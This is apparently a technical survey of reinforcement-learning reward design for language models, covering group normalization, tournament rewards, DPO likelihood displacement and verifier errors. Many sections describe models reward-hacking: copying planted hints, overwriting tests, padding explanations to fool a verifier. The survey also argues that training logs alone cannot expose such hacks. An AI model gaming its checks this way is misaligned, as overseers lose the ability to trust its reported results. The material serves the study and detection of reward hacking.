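A judge that grades answers one at a time tends to give similar answers nearly the same grade. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes groups whose scores all fall between about 0.8 and 0.9. When the judge graded the same answer repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as the scores within a group. Dividing by the group's spread turns this noise into full-sized advantages, as it does with trivial differences in length.

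*Elo-Evolve* (Zhao, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter judge on creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. The judge's own ratings were almost unrelated to the experts' (R² = 0.003). Comparing two pieces directly worked better, but the judge agreed with the experts only 55 to 64 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The paper concludes that scoring is 4.5 times as noisy as comparing, but that ratio comes from dividing by a slope of 0.028, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot.

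Better scoring can also help. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to generate interactive teaching pages, rewrote the judge's prompts and spread out scores that had crowded near the top of the scale. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test, run before training, that scores each answer several times and checks whether the differences between answers exceed the judge's noise. Neither step guarantees that the overall level of the scores is right. On 128 pages, CogEvol's reward averaged 0.54, while a human rating on the same 0-to-1 scale averaged 0.25.

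### Why the average is always one half

Suppose a judge compares four answers in every possible pair and must pick a winner each time. The six comparisons produce six wins. Each answer appears in three comparisons, and its reward is the share it wins, so the four rewards average 6/12 = 0.5. With K answers, there are K(K − 1)/2 wins across K(K − 1) appearances, so the average reward is always 0.5.

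If four answers win three, two, one and no comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. As long as the judge ranks the answers in a clear order, the rewards within a group are never all equal, and the rewards, their standard deviation and the advantages are the same whether the answers are all excellent, all bad or all reward hacks.

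When every answer in a group uses a hack, a pass/fail reward gives them all the same score, so training stops reinforcing the hack. Forced comparisons still pick winners among those answers, so training keeps reinforcing whichever version of the hack the judge prefers.

Ties can change the average reward, but that change doesn't reflect the quality of the answers. ArenaRL's formula for comparing every pair gives neither answer credit for a tie, so a mean below 0.5 shows only that the judge couldn't separate some answers.

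Developers can also start with ordinary scores and keep only their order. *GOPO* (2026) uses the example of five answers with reward-model scores of 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0. GRPO gives the best answer an advantage of 1.71 and the second-best −0.20, because the best score pulls the mean above all the others. GOPO replaces the scores with 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, so training reinforces the second-best answer too. Both methods remove information about how high the scores were overall, and GOPO also removes the size of the gaps between them. Here the original scores still exist, so the trainer can log them.

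### Tournaments

Comparing eight answers in every possible pair takes 28 calls to the judge. A knockout tournament takes seven. In *Tournament-GRPO* (May 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports using web search, with tournament results as the reward:

1. The model writes eight reports for the same question.
2. The trainer shuffles them and divides them into small sets.
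3. A 72-billion-parameter judge reads each set alongside a list of criteria for that question and picks the winners.
4. Each winner gets a point and goes through to the next round.
5. The trainer repeats the whole tournament up to eight times, adds up the points and rescales them so that the best report gets 1 and the worst gets 0.
6. It adds 1 for every report in the required format, then applies GRPO.

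In a single knockout, the champion collects three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each and the other four none. After rescaling, the eight rewards average 0.29, however good or bad the reports are. Over several tournaments, the average can vary, depending on how consistently the same reports win. The format reward is absolute, so if the model went from never using the format to always using it, the logged total for a single knockout would rise from 0.29 to 1.29, even if the reports were no better.

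The paper states that the tournament reward curve "cannot be used as a reliable convergence indicator", because the answers being compared keep changing. The team used training rewards only to check that the reward code was working normally, and measured progress on a separate benchmark.

On that benchmark, Deep Research Bench, the untrained model scored 32.13. After two passes through the training data, the best tournament setting reached 55.09. Comparing every pair reached 50.57, and the best method using individual scores, GDPO, reached 50.71. The paper's headline gain of 4.52 points is over comparing every pair, while the gain over GDPO, the strongest alternative, is 4.38. GRPO with one overall score per report reached 38.60 after the first pass but fell back to 32.14 after the second.

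These are single runs, and 55.09 is the best of ten tournament settings. The lowest scored 46.04, and six of the ten beat GDPO. The judge that supplied the training rewards also graded these results, which could favour methods that learned its preferences. The team had a different judge grade some of the models from the first pass. The four tournament models scored between 38.64 and 43.06, and the best alternative scored 35.50, so the gain doesn't come only from matching the training judge's preferences.

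### Variants of the ranking reward

ArenaRL seeds its knockout tournament by comparing each answer with one that the current model produces without random sampling. This keeps strong answers from eliminating each other early. That comparison answer changes as the model changes, so it is not a fixed standard, and the final reward depends only on rank.

Zhang's team tested the method on long research tasks, where the model often ran out of space before finishing. The model gave valid answers to 32 percent of test questions before RL, but to only 17 percent after GRPO with individual scores. Yet its win rate against a fixed set of baseline answers rose from 16.7 to 25.2 percent, because the calculation left out questions without a valid answer. If those questions had counted as losses, the win rate would have fallen from roughly 5.3 to 4.3 percent.

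With ArenaRL, 99 percent of answers were valid and the win rate was 64.3 percent. Its judge read the reasoning and tool calls as well as the final answers, while the GRPO judge saw only the final answers, so the extra information could explain part of the improvement.

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers two versions of a ranking reward. For open-ended tasks, the rewards are evenly spaced from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst, so they average 0.5 however good the answers are. For tasks with a verifier, the method adds a small bonus for rank to the correctness score. If every answer in a group has a different rank, the bonuses add up to the same total in every group, so the mean reward is accuracy plus a known constant and still tracks accuracy. This version also limits how negative a correct answer's advantage can be, so that ranking last among correct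 answers doesn't bring a heavy penalty.

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) keeps the verifier's reward in mixed groups and runs tournaments only in groups where the answers all passed or all failed. If a trainer logged only the resulting rewards, all-pass and all-fail groups would both average 0.5, assuming no ties, though the verifier's original scores would still distinguish them.

### When an answer changes its groupmates' rewards

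A reward can also depend on the group because a developer wants varied answers and gives each one a bonus for differing from the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) proves that GRPO then optimizes something other than the group's average reward.

When GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, it in effect uses the same baseline as RLOO and subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group from each answer's reward. This reduces noise without changing what training optimizes, as long as an answer doesn't affect the other answers' rewards. If it does, the baseline becomes part of what training optimizes.

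In a group of K answers, the expected update follows the answer's own reward plus α times its effect on the groupmates' total reward, with

α = −1/(K − 1)

α would have to be +1 to raise the group's average reward. Because α is negative, an answer scores higher when the other answers in its group get lower rewards. With two samples per prompt, α is −1, so lowering the other answer's reward by one point has the same effect as raising the answer's own reward by one point. With eight samples, α is −1/7, so the effect of each other answer's reward is weaker but still negative.

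The simplest example is a bonus for answers that differ from others in their group. In a group of two, both answers always receive the same bonus, which cancels when GRPO subtracts one reward from the other, so the bonus has no effect. It keeps a third of its proper weight in groups of four and three sevenths in groups of eight.

Gao and colleagues tested this on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each option. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, so that its answers would vary as the population's do. Each answer's reward was twice the share of people who chose it, minus the share of the other answers in its group that matched it.

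Suppose 60 percent of a country's people say yes and 40 percent say no. If two samples from the model agree, they get equal rewards and zero advantage. If they differ, yes gets a reward of 1.2 and no gets 0.8, so the model learns to always say yes.

The table shows the squared error between the model's answers and the survey results after 200 training steps. The untrained model's error was 0.197. Team-GRPO, the paper's corrected estimator, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's mean reward.

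| Method | Weight α | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1/(K − 1) | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 0 | 0.131 | not run | not run |
| Team-GRPO | +1 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

With two samples, GRPO made the model much worse at the task than before training. On 97 percent of the test questions, at least nine in ten of its answers were the same. Dividing by the standard deviation gave an error of 0.508, which was no improvement.

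The average of this reward tracks quality, unlike the average of a win rate. In the yes-or-no example, a model that matches the population averages 0.52, and one that always says yes averages 0.20. People monitoring the run could therefore detect the collapse by logging the mean raw reward.

Scores for individual answers can rise while the answers become less varied. On NoveltyBench, which tests for varied answers to open-ended prompts, GRPO with two samples raised the quality score of the first answer from 7.58 to 9.04 but reduced the number of distinct answers among ten samples from 4.33 to 2.65. Team-GRPO increased the number of distinct answers to 4.56.

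The paper classes tournament rewards as "harmless alone". Within-group win rates always add up to the same total, so GRPO cannot lower their group average. However, GRPO does give these rewards somewhat more weight relative to other rewards, by a factor of K/(K − 1).

### Reward models have no common zero

A reward model scores each answer separately, so the average score isn't fixed at one half. But if the model was trained only on comparisons, its scores for each prompt can include an arbitrary constant.

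Suppose a reward model scores two answers to one prompt 3 and 1, and two answers to another prompt −2 and −4. Both pairs have a score gap of 2, which the standard model of preferences converts into an 88 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. The scores therefore don't establish that the answers to the first prompt are better than the answers to the second.

A raw mean across prompts includes all these constants. If a later batch contains more prompts like the first one, the mean rises even if the model hasn't changed. Batch normalization also leaves the constants in the training signal, while group normalization removes them.

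In practice the per-prompt constants aren't completely arbitrary, because one network scores all the prompts and its design limits how the constants can vary. Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts with the same frozen reward model cancels the constants, so the difference in scores measures a change in the proxy reward. Subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt also cancels them. Subtracting one constant for the whole dataset leaves the differences between prompts in place.

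### The same problem in preference tuning

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Each pair has a chosen answer, which people or an AI judge preferred, and a rejected one. The loss depends on the margin, which is the difference between the two answers' log probabilities, each measured relative to a fixed reference model. It doesn't depend on how likely either answer is on its own.

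Suppose the chosen answer's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.05 and the rejected answer's from 0.08 to 0.01. The chosen answer goes from 1.25 times as likely as the rejected one to 5 times as likely. The margin, which is the log of that ratio, grows from 0.22 to 1.61, so the loss improves. But the two answers' combined probability drops from 0.18 to 0.06, and the other 0.12 goes to answers that nobody compared.

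Several papers in 2024 reported that the probability of chosen answers fell during training. That October, Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and showed that it can make training have the opposite of its intended effect. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to prefer "No" to "Never" as a one-word answer. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs. Some of that probability went to "No" with a space in front, which is harmless, but "Yes" also had one of the largest increases. In a more realistic test, they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

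The effect tends to be stronger when the two answers are similar. *DPO-Shift* (2025) explains that lowering the probability of the rejected answer then often lowers that of the chosen one too. Razin and colleagues prevented the loss of refusals by removing the pairs that their model represented most similarly. This worked better than adding a loss term to keep the chosen answers probable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists other proposed causes, including limited model capacity and the training before DPO. It also notes that DPO tends to harm performance on maths and reasoning, where few of the possible answers are correct and displaced probability can easily go to wrong ones.

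*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) shows that the decline can persist. In its experiments, a model trained with DPO on summaries made two passes through the data. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely during the first pass, 99.99 percent kept falling during the second, compared with 10.91 percent under the paper's modified loss.

The margin can grow while the chosen answers stay about as likely as before, if the rejected answers become less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied a loss with an extra term that supports the chosen answers. The implicit reward of the chosen answers, a scaled measure of how much more likely they had become, stayed within about 0.07 of zero, while that of the rejected answers fell to −14.2. This would be visible in separate logs of the two probabilities but not in the margin alone.

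### Comparing with fixed answers

Rewards based on comparisons can still reflect how good a whole group of answers is if each answer is compared with fixed references. *Tournament Style RL* (ICML 2026) collects a small set of reference answers before training and ranks them by quality. A judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. Four answers in a group can therefore all score 0.9 if they are excellent or 0.1 if they are bad. The method beat existing approaches on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred it. A team can also compute this win rate purely for monitoring.

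Fixed references can become too easy to beat. Once the model beats all of them every time, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero. The logged reward then stays at 1 even if answers improve, or get worse without falling below the best reference.

Elo-Evolve reduces this problem by switching to stronger opponents as the model improves. The opponents are three other models, whose answers Zhao's team generated in advance. An answer earns 1 if the judge prefers it to the opponent's and 0 otherwise. Because the opponents change, the win rate can stay flat while the model improves, so the trainer keeps an Elo rating for the model, as in chess. The rating rises when the model wins more often than the rating predicts. Its scale depends on the team's initial guesses of the opponents' strength, which range from 1400 to 2000.

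A setting called temperature controls how strongly the trainer favours opponents with ratings close to the model's own. At the lowest temperature, the trainer eventually used only one opponent, Qwen3-8B. The model reached an Elo rating of 2400, the highest of any setting. A model with that rating is expected to win about 91 percent of comparisons with an opponent rated 2000. But by step 900, its win rate on the separate benchmark AlpacaEval had dropped from 50.8 to 43.6 percent.

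The model more likely learned to produce answers that one judge preferred to one set of opposing answers. Zhao and colleagues blame a decline in the opponent, but the opponent's answers were stored and could not have changed. At a moderate temperature, which kept the opponents more varied, the rating reached 2300 and benchmark performance held up better.

The team had expected one way of exploiting the judge, writing longer answers than the opponent, so they automatically gave 0 to any answer more than 300 words longer than its opponent's. A rule like this blocks only the exploits that people think of in advance.

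A model can learn to exploit a frozen reward model even though the reward model's scale stays fixed. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a small study run on one consumer computer, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on short programming problems. The reward model's score rose from 0.442 to 0.615. The reward from running the code peaked at 0.617, then fell to 0.063 as the model settled on broken answers about 17 tokens long. Refitting the reward model 15 times during training left the reward from running the code at 0.397, but each refit can change the scale, so scores from before and after a refit aren't directly comparable.

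## Why the unnormalized reward can also miss a hack

Logging the raw reward for every rollout restores the average reward that normalization and filtering hide, but that average reflects only the scorer's grades. If the scorer gives a hack full marks, a hack raises the average as much as a correct answer does.

Researchers show this by plotting the proxy reward alongside a gold score, a more trusted measure that the optimizer never uses. Such curves go back to a 2023 study of learned reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern in a model trained on medical questions and rewarded according to a checklist of criteria. On harder health questions from outside the training data, both scores rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. By step 600, the proxy had risen to 72 percent and the gold score had fallen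 to about 28 percent.

Reward and accuracy can also diverge almost as soon as training starts. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used GRPO to train a model on legal reasoning. The reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out problems fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a larger set of 320 problems, the trained model missed 141 that it had answered correctly before training, and correctly answered only 4 that it had missed before. Its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

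An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce this curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so picking the highest-scoring answers can't lower true quality. The damage comes from errors that favour some kinds of answer over others.

### Acceptance rate and hacked share

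In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin describe a run with two numbers. The acceptance rate p, which the reward log gives, is the share of rollouts that pass. It equals the mean raw reward if a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. The hacked share q, which the reward log doesn't give, is the share of passing rollouts that are hacks. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the share of rollouts that are correct is p(1 − q), and the hack rate is pq.

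Suppose 60 percent of rollouts pass and a third of those are hacks, so 40 percent of all rollouts are correct. Later, 80 percent pass. If hacks now make up 40 percent of passing rollouts, then 48 percent of all rollouts are correct, and the model has improved even though it hacks more. If hacks make up 60 percent of passing rollouts, only 32 percent of all rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.80 in both cases.

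At any moment in training, correctness is falling if

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the rate at which correct answers disappear as passes shift towards hacks, and the right side is the rate at which correct answers appear because more rollouts pass. The paper models training as exact gradient ascent on the reward, under which p never falls. In that model, correctness can fall only while the reward is rising.

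### Why the hacked share grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin attribute the growth of the hacked share to two causes. One is hack bias, in which hacks contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the passes. As hacks become more common, more of each update goes toward making them more likely.

The other cause is leakage, which occurs when learning to avoid rejected answers also favours hacks over correct answers. Suppose rejected answers are usually badly formatted, correct ones are formatted better, and hacks are formatted perfectly because the model copies them from somewhere. Learning to format well then helps hacks most. Leakage can also be negative, which slows or reverses the growth of hacking.

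To write this as a formula, let g be the gradient of the log probability of a correct answer, meaning the direction in which to change the model's weights to raise that log probability fastest. Let h and n be the same for hacks and for rejected answers. The logarithm of the ratio of hacks to correct answers then changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q‖h − g‖²]

The hacked share grows whenever the sum of leakage, (h − g)·(g − n), and hack bias, q‖h − g‖², is positive. The factor p(1 − p) shrinks to zero as the fraction of rollouts that pass approaches 1, so the training signal vanishes here too.

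In the simplest case, a single prompt has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the passes. Li, Pandey and Chen describe the same drift towards the more common answer.

Moya's team simulated a slightly larger case, with eight prompts and an acceptance rate that started at two thirds. The reward rose regardless of the initial hacked share. Correctness rose throughout when that share was 10 percent, rose and then fell when it was 30 percent, and fell from the start when it was 50 percent.

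They then fixed the initial share at 30 percent, which made the initial hack bias 1.2, and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Correctness soon declined with leakage of +1, declined later with −1, and kept rising with −3. Whether and when correctness declined therefore depended partly on the features of answers that never earned a reward.

### A near-perfect pass rate with 2 percent correct

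The team also ran GRPO on a language model with half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave the model six digits and a rule for replacing every 1 and every 2 with a pair of digits. The model had to write the 12 digits that resulted, but the verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack. Before RL, the team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that the verifier would reject.

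RL lasted 20 rounds, with 16 answers per round. On test prompts, the acceptance rate rose to 99.4 percent and the hacked share rose from 56.2 to 97.8 percent, while correctness fell to 2.2 percent. All three changes occurred with each of the five random seeds. A different starting mixture gave a similar result, with correctness falling from 31.2 to 0.5 percent.

The experiment shows that a log can look almost perfect when the model gets about one problem in 45 right. It can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers had taught the model the hack and put it in every prompt.

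### Two runs with identical logs

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove that, without outside knowledge of which answers are correct, no log, however detailed, is guaranteed to expose the hacks.

Imagine two runs with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random numbers. Every answer the verifier accepts is correct in the clean run, but some are hacks in the hacked run. At the first step, both runs draw the same prompt, the model writes the same answers, and the verifier gives them the same rewards. The trainer then makes the same update, so the next step also starts from the same model. By induction, the logs match at every step, including the text of every rollout, the weights, the gradients and anything computed from them.

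An alarm that uses only the log must therefore either go off in both runs, giving a false alarm in the clean one, or stay silent in both, missing the hacks. If the alarm involves chance, its detection rate in the hacked run equals its false-alarm rate in the clean one. Collecting more data from the same verifier doesn't help, because the argument applies to logs of any length.

Even someone who knows that a run contains hacks can't identify them from the logs alone. Two runs could have identical logs even if the accepted answers that are hacks in one are correct in the other, and vice versa. A method that uses only the logs would give an accepted answer the same label in both runs, so it would be wrong in one of them.

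The same swap shows that no remedy is guaranteed to work. If an update makes hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer, it would make correct answers rarer without making hacks rarer if the labels were reversed. This is also true of a KL penalty, although the penalty limits how far the hack rate can move from the reference model's. The paper bounds this change by √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence over whole answers. A divergence of 0.02 keeps the hack rate within 10 percentage points of the reference model's, but a divergence of 0.5 allows a change of up to 50 points.

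### Reading transcripts can still work

The proof assumes that any accepted answer could be either correct or a hack. In a coding task, for example, replacing the tests with print statements could count as a correct solution, which anyone who understands the task can rule out.

The log already contains the text of the rollouts, but it doesn't supply an understanding of the task. A person or model reading the transcripts can. The theorem doesn't make that reading pointless because, as the paper acknowledges, knowing the task's requirements can rule out the alternatives on which the proof depends.

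Automatic alarms can also work on particular tasks. For example, if people know that hacks on a task tend to be unusually short, an alarm for short answers may catch them. The theorem only rules out an alarm that works whatever the correct answers are.

The formulas depend on the assumption that the verifier never rejects correct answers, but this limit doesn't. If the verifier does reject some correct answers, p(1 − q) leaves them out, and even more possibilities can't be told apart from the log. The proof also assumes that the verifier stays the same throughout the run. If someone spots a hack and adds a test to catch it, the test introduces the kind of outside knowledge that the proof excludes.

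### Correcting the update with audits

Moya's team supplied that knowledge through audits, which show whether an accepted answer is correct. From the audited answers, the trainer estimates which weight change would make hacks more likely and adjusts the weights in the opposite direction. The full method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of this adjustment that would change the acceptance rate. If the correction makes hacks less likely without slowing the growth in acceptance, it must make correct answers more likely.

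On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2 percent, compared with 2.2 percent under plain GRPO. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2 percent and needed an average of 72 audits per run instead of 293. With this partial auditing, each hack found counted four times to account for the unchecked answers.

Without the projection, the method did at least as well by the end, at 98.4 percent with full auditing and 96.1 percent with a quarter of the auditing. The projection mainly sped up progress. After five rounds, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0 percent with it and 65.6 percent without it.

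The correction is separate from the normalized reward, so it can act on a group in which every answer passes, provided some are correct and some are hacks. If every answer is a hack and the team audits them all, the group adds nothing to the correction, because this estimate also compares each answer with the rest of its group. The audits in this experiment had no errors because a program computed the right answers, but wrong labels would weaken the method.

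### Random errors and systematic errors

Many verifier errors do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups. With up to 20 percent of groups reversed, the model's final score under the correct tests was within 1 percentage point of its score after training without errors, though the uncertainty at 20 percent allows a loss of nearly 3 points.

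Reversing a group's results flips the sign of every advantage in that group. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60 percent of its normal strength. But the raw reward is misleading, because a true average of 0.90 appears in the log as 0.74.

These errors were random and changed each time a prompt came up, so the model couldn't learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model can learn to trigger. They trained models on decimal arithmetic, and training with an exact verifier raised accuracy from about 20 to 90 percent. They then made the verifier accept any answer containing a chosen word.

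When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to start with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so accuracy levelled off below what the exact verifier achieved. When the word was "python", they learned to write code-like text followed by a made-up result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The results differed because each word came with different habits. Among phrases that were common before training, those that tended to appear in wrong answers led to collapse, and those that tended to appear in right answers led to a plateau.

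The verifier's initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. In another test, a verifier that accepted wrong answers close to the right one on only one side made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse final accuracy. Li, Pandey and Chen found that two equally large repairs to a verifier led to very different accuracy. They recommend checking whether the verifier accepts the wrong answers that the model already tends to give across many prompts.

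When Egashira and colleagues switched to an exact verifier on every tenth step, runs that would have levelled off mostly recovered, but the collapsing run still collapsed. That run needed the exact verifier on every second step.

### Scoring every rollout twice

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares seven kinds of faulty verifier on a task where the true score of every rollout can also be computed. The task is to explain why a set of security rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email. The decision depends on ten features, including the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains passwords.

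There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a program can check them all. For each decision, it finds every minimal reason, a smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever the values of the others. The true score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of the best-matching minimal reason that the explanation cites. An explanation also loses points if it is too long or states the wrong decision.

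The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each verifier, with groups of eight rollouts. Every run started from the same model, which had a true score of 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Training directly on the true score raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of 0.871.

The table shows most of the runs. The final reward was recorded during training, while the true score comes from the 96 held-out cases, so the two columns describe different explanations.

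| What the verifier scores | Result | Final reward in training | Final true score | Features cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true score (two runs) | improvement | 0.932, 0.887 | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Whether the cited features settle the decision (two runs) | padding | 1.000, 0.988 | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | padding | 1.000 | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
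| Only whether the stated decision is right | starvation | 1.000 | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| The true score, with 15 percent of features misread (two runs) | dilution | 0.515, 0.346 | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
| The true score, with 30 percent of features misread | dilution | 0.456 | 0.641 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| The true score under rules with one missing (two runs) | no clear harm | 0.619, 0.458 | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
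| The true score, with a language model identifying the cited features | no clear harm | 1.000 | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

Four of these runs finished with a training reward of 1.000, but their true scores ranged from 0.667, below the starting model's, to 0.865, about the same as training on the true score produced. A final reward of 0.46 was just as ambiguous, since the true score was 0.840 when the verifier's rules were incomplete and 0.641 when the verifier misread 30 percent of the features.

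### Four patterns

Padding is the clearest case of reward hacking. One verifier checked whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to settle the decision. Citing more features can never lower the verifier's score, so citing all of them earns the maximum score. On the held-out cases in one run, the verifier's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features to justify blocking an email, and five of them were irrelevant. Its verifier score was 1.00, but its true score was 0.55.

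The number of cited features rose well above its starting range only in the padding runs. Explanations in those runs got slightly shorter, from 65–70 words to just under 60, so an alarm for long answers would have missed the hack. Counting features works because someone who understands the task knows that irrelevant features make an explanation worse.

Starvation occurred when the verifier checked only the stated decision. Nearly every rollout got it right, so the rewards in the group were identical on 137 of the 150 steps and gave no training signal. The final true score of 0.714 was within the margin of error of the starting score.

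In the dilution runs, the verifier made random errors, either missing a feature that the explanation cited or counting one that it didn't. With a 15 percent chance of error per feature, the verifier misread at least one feature in about 80 percent of rollouts. Training continued on every step, but much of the signal was wrong. Unlike in the padding runs, the verifier's scores were lower than the true ones. With errors on only 5 percent of features, the true score still reached 0.821.

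The remaining verifiers did little or no harm because they mostly ranked explanations correctly. Deleting one security rule from the verifier's copy made its scores much too low, but better explanations still tended to score higher. Group normalization removes the overall level of the scores, so this error did little damage to training, but it would still mislead anyone monitoring the raw reward.

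### Testing the verifier before training

Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if its scores are higher than the true scores on average, and pessimistic if they are lower. They measured this bias before training, using 60 cases and six kinds of prepared explanation, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. They also measured selection error, the chance that the verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, counting a tie as half an error.

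The verifier that checked only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. The one that checked whether the cited features settled the decision had an error of 0.208. With a rule missing, the error was at most 0.042.

These measurements matched the patterns. Verifiers with low selection error did little harm. Among those with higher error, the optimistic ones led to padding and the pessimistic ones to dilution. Starvation depends on the model as well as the verifier, so predicting it requires a short trial run to measure how often all the rewards in a group are equal.

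The team also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning how far a run's final true score fell below the 0.871 average from training on the true score:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a training signal

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The team explains the difference by arguing that an optimistic verifier rewards a bad habit that the model can adopt, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes training signal by marking down good answers. For the padding run that ended at 0.667, the formula gives damage of 0.21, close to the actual 0.204. For the starvation run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.158. The team fitted the formula after these runs, so the close match in the padding run was not a prediction.

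The test was more useful for the language-model judge. At the start of training, the judge's scores averaged 0.884 while the true scores averaged 0.731, so the team informally expected the model to hack the judge. But the selection error was only 0.090, and by the end the run did as well as a run trained on the true score.

Using such a test elsewhere requires example answers of known quality. Here a program supplied the true scores, but for most tasks people would have to write and rank the examples. The test can also miss a hack that isn't in any of the examples. This test revealed the weakness to padding because the researchers had included padded explanations.

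### What failed to replicate

The team repeated the work with different software and hardware, a second model and several training settings. The verifier that had led to padding did so again in all ten comparisons. In each one, the true score ended lower than in matching runs trained on the true score, and in seven the difference was more than two standard errors.

The size of the damage did not replicate. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The team tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, but none explained the difference. The constants in the damage formula fell to 0.565 and 0.175. Optimistic verifiers still did more harm per unit of selection error, but the ratio between the constants could be anywhere from 1.0 to 10.5.

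Starvation was more harmful than it first appeared. In one repeat, the model trained on the decision alone lost 0.094, as much as the model that learned to pad, while its training reward stayed at the maximum. The effect of random errors also depended on the optimizer. Under an earlier recipe with a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on gradient size, misreading 15 percent of features lowered the true score to 0.083.

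The team also tested models from the original runs on 80 cases based on real, published security policies. The model that had learned to pad had the highest average true score of the six, 0.779, although the differences were within error. It cited nearly every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965, and on these policies that outweighed its precision of 0.702. The team could see the padding only by looking at precision and recall separately.

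## Absolute measurements to track during a run

People monitoring a run can't rely on its log to reveal a reward hack, so they need measurements that the optimizer doesn't use, made against a fixed standard. Each measurement misses something, but together they can distinguish runs that look the same in every relative metric.

### Three runs with matching relative metrics

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward of 1 if its code passes a task's tests and 0 if not, with eight rollouts per group. At the start, every rollout passes in 30 percent of groups, every rollout fails in another 30 percent, and half the rollouts pass in each of the remaining groups. Three runs begin from this model. In the first, the agent improves until the all-fail groups have become all-pass groups. In the second, it gets worse until the all-pass groups have become all-fail groups. In the third, it tries to overwrite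 the tests in every rollout and succeeds in 80 percent of them. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Measurement | Start | Honest improvement | Falling quality | Hack in every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantages in mixed groups | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Share of uniform groups | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mean reward, mixed groups only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean raw reward, all rollouts | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
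| Held-out accuracy, tests the agent can edit | 48% | 75% | 21% | 79% |
| Held-out accuracy, locked tests | 47% | 74% | 20% | 3% |
| Second scorer's average grade | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Win rate against frozen reference solutions | 35% | 55% | 14% | 2% |
| Rollouts that edit the tests | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Median length in tokens | 600 | 900 | 900 | 250 |
| Drift from the starting model (KL per token) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
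| Entropy per token | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

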